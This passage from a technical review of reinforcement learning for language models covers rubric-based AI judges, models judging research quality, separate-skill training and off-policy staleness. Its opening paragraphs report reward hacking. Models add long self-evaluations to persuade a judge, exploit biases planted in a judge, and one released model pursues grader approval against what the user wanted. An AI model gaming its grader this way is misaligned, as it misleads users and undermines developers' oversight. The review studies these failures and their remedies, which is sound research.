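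In one crude trick, described in work cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, models added long evaluations of their own answers to convince the judge that they had met the rubric. Other tricks are harder to isolate because a real judge has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge, much as Egashira and colleagues planted trigger words in an arithmetic checker. This lets researchers see when a model starts to exploit a bias and compare how easily it discovers and exploits different ones.

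Users may already be noticing something similar in released models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is a commentator's impression and doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare answers from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

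Ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower on every other measure, by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on claims being true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Answer A in the market example illustrates this, since it contains everything the rubric asks for.

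Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The evidence that weighting caused the decline is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration once. The overall ratings also came from models, not physicians. HealthBench scores rose during the same strong-judge run, but that doesn't settle the matter, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards responses for including something.

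### How well models judge quality

A model that could recognise good work without a detailed rubric would avoid many of these problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research proposals, whose quality even experts find hard to judge.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another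 researcher would agree on these 77% of the time.

The tested models agreed with the researchers on 41% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, rising from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agent tasks. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable. But there is no sign that general progress has closed the gap between the models and the researchers.

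Part of the trouble was the order of presentation, since swapping the two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the research question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

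Those 18 pairs matter most for training, because GRPO always compares attempts at the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a model can separate good proposals from bad ones in general and still judge poorly between attempts at the same prompt.

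Some models became more accurate when given the researchers' general scoring guide. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60%, while Kimi K3's rose only from 58% to 59%. Adding examples of researchers' preferences had mixed effects, partly because the models used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form an opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would produce useful results.

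Models do better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, saw the results and decided what to try next, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37). Baig and colleagues did not test that model, and designing an experiment is a different skill from comparing two proposals. Still, the contrast fits the pattern that models are much stronger when results give them feedback.

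### Remedies

Using a better judge has the clearest measured benefit, but it costs more. A developer can also get more precise scores from a cheap judge. A judge ordinarily gives a single score, which doesn't show its uncertainty. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the result is 7.4. Single scores tied in 27% of comparisons between attempts at a set of command-line tasks, and averaging breaks many of these ties.

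They measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 score levels in place of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repeated judgements in place of 1 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three criteria combined in place of any one alone | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Used as a training reward, the method made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on robot tasks but only 1.1 times on mathematics. Neither result shows how well it would work on essays or market analyses. Repeating a judgement averages out random errors, but it can't remove a bias that affects every repetition.

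Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. To detect hacking, it regularly has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers, and counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge doesn't. Dropping criteria doesn't help if the rubric lacks one it needs. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, and can be combined with methods like *Rubric Dropout*. Researchers have also added criteria that forbid known tricks, or written new criteria during training by comparing pairs of the model's answers. These comparisons can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, such as answers that keep getting longer, but only if whoever compares the answers recognises the problem.

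A developer can also stop training before it makes the model worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could not have spotted that peak from the judge's own scores. This test needs no outside judge, but because it relies on the same rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

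Cieślak and Łubiński's advice to test each check on its own kind of failure also applies to judges, because testing against overall success can favour the worse judge. In their example with online comments, a comment counted as a success if it expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A classifier for annoyance scored 0.68 at detecting annoyance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.44 when tested against overall success. A version that mixed in information about gratitude scored only 0.57 at detecting annoyance, but 0.68 against overall success.

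For the market analysis, the easiest improvement is to have a program check the figures and the length, so that the judge only has to assess the argument and the risks. Neither measures whether the advice is wise, so someone who knows the market still has to read a sample of the answers without the rubric, especially the highest-scoring ones.

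## Training the parts of a task as separate skills

A developer can divide a task into parts and train the model on each part in an environment with its own check, whereas a rubric divides only the grading. For example, a model writing a market analysis has to find the relevant documents, put the figures into a spreadsheet, calculate growth rates and explain the result. A program can check whether the model found the right documents and whether the spreadsheet's totals are correct. Software work divides similarly into tasks like locating a bug and fixing a failing test.

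*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for training separate skills, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. The hope is that an AI model will combine these skills when it is given a whole job.

### When the whole task is too hard

Training the parts separately helps most when the model almost never completes the whole task. Suppose a task has three parts and the model succeeds at each one 10% of the time. If the successes are independent, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. When the model practises one part alone, 81% of groups contain at least one success. Once practice has raised the success rate on each part to 80%, the model completes the whole task about half the time, which is close to ideal for training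 on the whole task.

*TD-Grokking* (Xi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to problems on which the model never earns a reward, splitting them during training into subproblems that a program can check. "Grokking" means a sudden jump in performance after a long period without visible progress. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the subproblems from a worked solution and always puts the original problem last. A model that can do only the first half of a problem then gets some reward. If only the final answer were checked, it would get zero, the same as a model that went wrong in the first line.

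The subproblems have to be well chosen. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) found that 21.6% of the splits made by rules of thumb failed, and it sets three conditions for a valid subproblem. Differentiating x² as a step in differentiating sin(x²) meets all three, because it is easier than the original problem, its answer (2x) appears in the full answer (2x · cos(x²)), and the chain rule guarantees the connection between the two. No such rule exists for dividing up a market analysis, so a developer has to judge which parts matter and then test the model on the whole analysis.

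### Whether the skills combine

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on separate skills with training on combined tasks. They used data structures, such as lists and search trees, because a program can compute the right answer exactly. A separate-skill task required one change, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A combined task required the model to make several changes in a row and report the final list. For example, inserting the 4, deleting the first number and then inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained some copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on separate-skill tasks and others on combined tasks, for the same number of steps.

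Practice on single changes made the model better at single changes but barely helped with a series of insertions, and helped little or not at all with a series that mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on whole series improved both. The difference was largest on tasks where the model had to work through several branches and then merge the results. All the models could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the one trained only on those operations soon fell to near-zero accuracy as the problems got longer.

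A series of changes provides more practice per attempt than a single change, so the comparison is not quite equal. But the extra practice can't explain the result for branching tasks, because the models had almost nothing left to learn about the individual operations. He et al. saw the same pattern in a small test with software tools, where practice on requests that needed one function call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several.

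*OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

Models do much better when their training includes some combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. A correct final answer is then good evidence that the intermediate answer was right too. Training on two-part problems greatly improved accuracy on three-part ones:

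| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first made sure a model knew several functions that transform text strings. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including in pairings it had not practised, and the model could then combine more than two. The ability carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

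*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial language of symbols, where the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. The model received only a pass or fail for its final answer, yet it learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models first mastered expressions that divide the work evenly, like (8 + 4) × (7 − 5). They still struggled with expressions like 8 − (4 × (7 − 5)), in which most of the work is on the right. This may be because the model has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

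Most of these results make sense if combining skills is itself a skill that a model has to practise. The models that failed to combine skills had practised them only separately, while Yuan and colleagues' models and those in *Composition-RL* had practised combinations.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. The model improved substantially if it had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but not at all if it had seen only the separate problems. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that, without the two-problem examples, the model almost never solved a chain of three or more, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, as with Qu's first Qwen model.

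### When checking only the final result is enough

A check of the final result doesn't show which steps in a chain were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when a model can learn the right steps anyway. In their simplified setting, the model already has a set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

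ρ = P(pass, if the model uses the skill here) / P(pass, if it does not)

The average update makes the model more likely to use that skill at that step if ρ is above 1, and less likely if ρ is below 1. A final check is therefore enough when getting each step right makes a pass more likely, even if other steps are wrong. If the right skill has at least a fixed advantage at every step and the wrong ones have none, the number of updates needed grows at most with the square of the chain's length.

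If each wrong step halves the chance of passing, the ratio ρ for a right step is at least 2, however long the chain is. But some tasks give no credit for being nearly right. In one example, the model reads a row of ones and zeros and has to learn which positions to add up, but the check shows only whether it correctly called the total odd or even. Any wrong set of positions gives the right answer half the time. With 20 positions, ρ starts at about 1.000002, and learning time grows exponentially with the length of the row.

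Whether a model learns the right method can also depend on where it starts. For example, a task might have two steps, where using the right method at both always passes, using a shortcut at both passes half the time, and mixing the two always fails. If the model chooses the right method with probability p at each step, it passes with probability p after using the right method at the first step, and with probability (1 − p)/2 after using the shortcut. The right method therefore has the advantage only when p is above one third. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model that starts training with p above one third learns the right method, while one that starts below it learns the shortcut and stays at a 50% pass rate.

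Their result about the square of the length applies to the number of updates, not attempts. In their analysis, the model tries each problem until it succeeds and learns only from the successes. If it chooses the right skill half the time and each wrong step halves its chance of passing, at first it completes a 20-step chain in 0.3% of attempts, or about once every 300. The analysis also assumes that training changes only which skills the model chooses, not how well it performs them.

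Starting with shorter chains reduces this problem. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, based on a theory of how transformers learn such tasks. In their theory, how well final rewards work depends on how smoothly the training problems increase in difficulty. A large gap in difficulty leads to sudden, grokking-like transitions in learning.

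*Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to let training reinforce a whole chain before the model has ever completed it. Ordinary training adds up the probabilities of all the ways to succeed, whereas this method uses only the best one. It can therefore join successful pieces of different attempts into a solution that the model has never produced in a single attempt. The paper reports gains of up to 16 points over the strongest baseline.

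### What separate practice leaves out

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job needs five skills and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it completes 0.95⁵ = 77% of jobs, assuming that the errors are independent. With twenty skills, it completes 36%:

| Reliability of each skill | 5 skills | 20 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
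| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors may not be independent. In the twenty-skill case, the model would complete 95% of jobs if all the errors fell on the same difficult jobs, and none if every error fell on a different job.

A model's reliability at a skill in separate practice can also differ from its reliability when it uses that skill within a job. He and colleagues prove this with an example in which a model builds a list by inserting numbers one at a time. Suppose it makes a mistake only when the list already has nine entries. If its practice tasks cover lists of zero to nine entries equally, it gets 90% of them right, but it fails every time it has to build a list of ten.

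A model can make up for unreliable skills by noticing and fixing its mistakes. If it fixed half of its errors, the effective reliability of each skill would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and it would complete 60% of twenty-skill jobs instead of 36%. Practising the skills separately gives it little chance to learn this, because each attempt ends before an error can cause trouble later in the job.

Choosing which skill to use is another ability that may have no environment of its own, but a model can learn it from whole problems. In their main experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two kinds of arithmetic problem. One asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. The other gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They first taught models one method or both, using problems of two to five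 steps, and then used reinforcement learning. Accuracy on problems of six to nine steps was:

| Methods taught beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random, but within about 40 steps of training on the harder problems, it learned to match the method to the problem. Models that knew only one method never discovered the other. This suggests teaching a model several methods first, then training it on whole tasks that require it to choose among them.

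Training a model to notice that someone has asked the wrong question is harder. In the cargo-bike example, the model could find the right file, copy the 40% growth figure and calculate a forecast from it, all correctly. Every part would pass its check, but the forecast would be useless because the subsidy behind the growth is about to end. A developer could write tasks with flaws like this and reward the model for pointing them out. But the developer has to think of the flaws, and the model may learn to find only flaws of that sort.

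### Whether the training carries over to other work

No developer can build an environment for every duty in every job, so the value of this approach depends on how well it carries over to work the model never practised. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the leading developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce general problem-solving skills, like making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model could then pick up the details of a particular job from its context.

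In his December 2025 essay, Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses that people are valuable workers because nobody has to build a training loop for each small part of their job. Her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the next task will be different, and a typical job involves a hundred such tasks a day.

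Patel also argues that if developers really expected models to learn on the job soon, they would have no reason to spend money teaching them Excel first. This argument is weaker, because a company can sell a model that knows Excel today even if it expects models to learn such skills by themselves in a few years. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in common tools like browsers and terminals. His case is strongest for duties that differ between companies and from one day to the next.

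One reply is that AI could also create the training tasks, as coding agents already did for *CUA-Gym*. If agents can write environments and checks cheaply, many more duties become worth training for, even if each still takes as many attempts as before. Models could then become very good at a wide range of work without any improvement in how they learn.

For the biologist's slides, however, getting correct labels for the check is harder than writing the environment, because the labels have to come from someone who knows how that laboratory prepares its slides. Automation is also easier before release, when the developer can choose common duties and spread the cost over all users. After release, the developer would have to build practice tasks from each customer's own work, with much less data for each.

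The evidence for transfer is mixed. In *RLVE*, training on more environments improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but in *CUA-Gym*, gains were much smaller on unfamiliar websites than on desktop tasks. He and colleagues found only modest improvements on tasks that needed new skills, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when problems needed a new strategy. Models seem better at combining familiar skills in new ways than at learning new ones. But He and colleagues trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, for only 30 steps in the main experiments, so their results are weak evidence of what much longer training does for leading models.

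Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models may get worse when people use them with longer contexts than their training included. Patel takes this as another hint that transfer is limited, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The experiments on composition are some evidence against his view, since training on two-part problems did help with three-part ones.

All these experiments measured transfer to other tasks that a program can check. For work that no program can check, the *TASTE* results are discouraging, because some of the models that did best on agent tasks were near chance at judging research proposals. But *TASTE* did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training helped. A direct test would be to train one model only on checkable tasks and have experts compare its market analyses from before and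 after training, without knowing which were which.

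## Why stored attempts go stale as the model changes

GRPO normally uses each attempt once or a few times and then discards it, even though an attempt at a software task can take an hour and a half to generate. Training repeatedly on old attempts would save compute, but the policy gradient is an average over attempts by the current model. After one update, the stored attempts come from a slightly different model, and the difference grows with further updates.

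### Correcting for an older model

Suppose a model uses algebra in 10% of its attempts at a problem and trial and error in the other 90%. Training then raises the share of algebra to 20%. A store of 100 old attempts contains only 10 that use algebra, but the current model would use it in 20 of 100. To correct for this, the trainer can count each old algebra attempt twice and each of the others about 0.89 times (80/90).

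The same correction works in general. Let μ(y) be the probability that the older model makes attempt y, and π(y) the probability that the current model makes it. For any quantity f(y), such as an attempt's contribution to the gradient,

Σ π(y) · f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y)

The left side averages over the current model's attempts. The right side averages over the older model's attempts, each weighted by the importance ratio w = π(y)/μ(y). The correction is exact on average if the older model could have made every attempt the current one might make.

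The trouble comes with long outputs. The probability of an attempt is the product of its token probabilities, so w is the product of one ratio per token, and small changes can multiply into a huge one:

| Tokens in the attempt | Every token 1% more likely | 1% changes in random directions (typical factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 |

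Real changes fall somewhere between these columns. Training strengthens habits, so many tokens in the same attempt may become more likely together.

A few extreme ratios can make an update too noisy to be useful. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measures this with the effective sample size, computed from the ratios w as (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many attempts contribute meaningfully to the average. If 511 attempts have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 21,000, the effective sample size is 1.05, so the batch of 512 is about as noisy as a single attempt. The correction is still right on average, but averaging out the noise would take far more attempts than anyone would generate.

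### Clipping and the bias it brings

GRPO avoids the product by calculating a separate ratio wₜ for each token. For an attempt with advantage A, it maximises

min( wₜ · A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the given limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token in a failed attempt stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

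This reduces the noise but biases the gradient in two ways. First, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely the model was to produce the text before it. Suppose the two models in the algebra example differ only in how often they choose algebra at the first token. That token has a ratio of 2, but every later token has a ratio of 1, because both models continue an algebraic solution the same way. The later tokens therefore count half as much as they should.

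The other bias affects rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 1.3% passes the upper limit, while one that starts at 90% can never pass it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that, with 16 rounds of updates per batch, clipping removed certain tokens after the first update, so they contributed nothing to later ones. The paper's alternative, CISPO, limits the size of the ratio but keeps every token in the gradient. Khatri and colleagues adopted CISPO for ScaleRL after it reached a higher ceiling than the clipping used in *DAPO*.

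Clipping also can't move a model back once it has changed too much. On the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, and one large step can take the model well past the limits. After that, the clipped tokens provide no gradient to move it back.

Developers can instead use the ratio for the whole attempt and either cap it or discard attempts that exceed the cap. Huang and colleagues found that a cap of 8 delayed collapse the longest among such methods. But an attempt that should have a weight of 21,000 then gets a weight of 8, so this also reduces noise but adds bias.

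### How much lag training tolerates

Developers accept some staleness because asynchronous training, in which generation and updates run at the same time, leaves fewer processors idle. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how an attempt can become stale both while the model is writing it and while it waits to be used in training. In that paper's tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing older attempts slowed early learning.

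Comparing raw pass rates can make stale attempts look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), attempts from the current weights passed 58.9% of the time, and attempts one version old passed 55.6%. Almost all of the gap disappeared when the comparison used problems of equal difficulty, because harder problems led to longer attempts, which were more likely to finish after a weight update and count as stale. Slightly old attempts were therefore about as likely to be correct as current ones on comparable problems, though training on them could still be harmful.

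Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested the effect on training directly. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using plain GRPO without extra corrections, and varied the learning rate and how often the generator received new weights. Both models gave the same results:

| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
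|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse at update 32 | Collapse at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 320 |

Stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Whether a lag of 32 updates is safe therefore depends on the learning rate, because the model changes more in 32 large steps than in 32 small ones.

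A lower learning rate can also only delay the collapse. With 32 updates between refreshes, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Reducing it further to 8 × 10⁻⁸ kept training stable for about 1,400 updates. These thresholds apply only to this set-up, as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lasted twice as long before collapsing at the same learning rates.

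Corrections extend the range considerably. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and choose a baseline that reduces the noise in the weighted gradient. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, capped ratios alone led to collapse at a lag of 10 updates, while their method stayed stable at 128. It also saved computing time:

| Task | Fresh attempts | Asynchronous, with corrections |
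|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles, lag of 10 | 38.4% in 143.2 GPU-hours | 41.9% in 89.6 |
| MATH-500, lag of 10 | 72.0% in 134.4 GPU-hours | 71.6% in 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, lag of 2 | 26.7% in 420.2 GPU-hours | 27.8% in 168.9 |

Asynchronous training's 2.5-fold saving on AIME is partly due to stopping earlier, after 220 steps instead of 300. The saving per step was about 1.8-fold.

Other methods give similar results. *GAC* (2026), which adjusts updates based on how closely successive gradients align, reached 53.7% across seven reasoning benchmarks at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for fresh attempts. Competing corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower, and plain GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) excludes the tokens with the most extreme ratios. In tests on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this matched on-policy results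 using attempts at least 256 updates old.

### When identical weights give different probabilities

Attempts can be off-policy even when the model hasn't changed, because the generation and training software round differently. This is partly because the two programs add the same numbers in different orders. ScaleRL reduced the mismatch with a more precise last layer.

The common number format BF16 makes this worse because it rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078. The older format FP16 also uses 16 bits but represents numbers near 1 eight times as finely, so both orders give the same result here, about 1.0059. FP16 covers a much narrower range of sizes, which is why most developers moved to BF16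 for pretraining.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested how much this matters. They collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in between 20% and 80% of its attempts. A reliable method should eventually solve nearly all of them during training. They ran the main comparisons in two software frameworks:

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
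|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, capped token ratios | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, attempts with extreme ratios discarded | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient in FP16 | About 99% | Stable |

FP16 made the mismatch over whole attempts about 24 times smaller. Rounding errors ruined training even though the choice of format had no consistent effect on the model's test scores beforehand. BF16 also destabilised training for a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama and in a run with LoRA, so the problem isn't limited to this test.

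Higher numerical precision doesn't fix staleness caused by old weights. Huang and colleagues found that FP16 delayed collapse at a lag of 12 updates but didn't prevent it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes rounding error from staleness. Better numerical methods reduce the rounding gap, while more frequent refreshes and a limit on lag reduce the gap between weight versions.

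### Why older game-playing agents could reuse their experience

This sensitivity is surprising because agents that learned Atari games in the 2010s trained on large stores of old play, and nobody had to match two programs' rounding. One explanation is that noise was a bigger problem than bias for those agents, which started from nothing and got very little information from each game. A gradient that was slightly wrong on average still pointed roughly towards better play. A language model's weights have already been finely adjusted by extensive pretraining. Most changes to them make the model worse, so a small but consistent error in the gradient can do serious damage.

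This explanation is plausible, but the algorithms also differ. Many of the game-playing agents learned to estimate the value of each action, which they could do from recorded play, whichever policy had chosen the action. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of whole attempts, so its updates depend on which policy generated them. Game-playing agents trained with policy gradients also capped importance ratios or limited the age of their data.

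The strongest evidence that the algorithm matters comes from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, doesn't use importance weights. It trains the model so that, for each stored attempt,

β · ln(π(y)/μ(y)) ≈ r − V

where r is the reward, V is a kind of average reward for the group, and β controls how far the model may move. An attempt that beats V should become more likely by a set amount, and the loss pulls the model back if it overshoots. The logarithm also turns the product of token ratios into a sum. A 1% rise in each of 1,000 tokens gives about 10, not 21,000.

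Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with only two sets of stored attempts, each generated before a round of training. Some attempts were about 400 updates old by the time the model trained on them. Their model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with a version of GRPO, while using about 200,000 attempts instead of 650,000. The comparison is imperfect because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score. Even so, the experiment shows that a language model can learn from old attempts. That weakens the idea that pretrained models are too delicate to train on them, though such delicacy may still help explain why GRPO is fragile.

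*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) attributes such results to the fact that training without importance weights targets a more cautious change than its formula suggests, especially for attempts with a high advantage. Old attempts therefore seem usable as long as the method limits how far they can move the model.

### A model trained on its own saved outputs

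Stale data can harm a model even when training uses no rewards. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-32B, which already followed instructions well. The researchers had it answer prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, saved the answers unedited, and then fine-tuned the same model on them with supervised learning.

In theory, this should have changed nothing, because the average of ∇log p over an unlimited supply of a model's own fresh outputs is zero. Yet the model's score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, fell at every practical learning rate. Gradually lowering the rate to zero stopped the decline but didn't restore the original score.

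Thinking Machines suggests that stored answers go stale because a finite batch never matches the model's probabilities exactly. If the model says "however" in 10% of its answers, a batch may contain it in 12%, and training on that batch changes the weights slightly. The saved answers now come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, so training that began on-policy has become off-policy. Over a long answer, small departures can then lead the model into text unlike anything in the saved set, where it has had no practice.

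In a separate experiment, the company tested a way to repair damage from training. It wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on them. This taught the model about the company but badly damaged its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in 30% chat data written by Qwen3-8B itself prevented most, but not all, of the damage.

The repair was on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The score is

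log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

given everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.7. On average, these scores push the student towards the teacher by reducing the reverse KL divergence, the KL divergence measured on the student's own text.

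The student writes new text for each step, so the data moves with it, while the teacher stays fixed. For the repair, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from Tülu 3 and had nothing to do with the company's documents:

| Model | Questions about the company | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
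| The mixed-data model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. But the experiment used a model trained on the mixture, so it doesn't show whether distillation could undo the much larger loss from training on documents alone.

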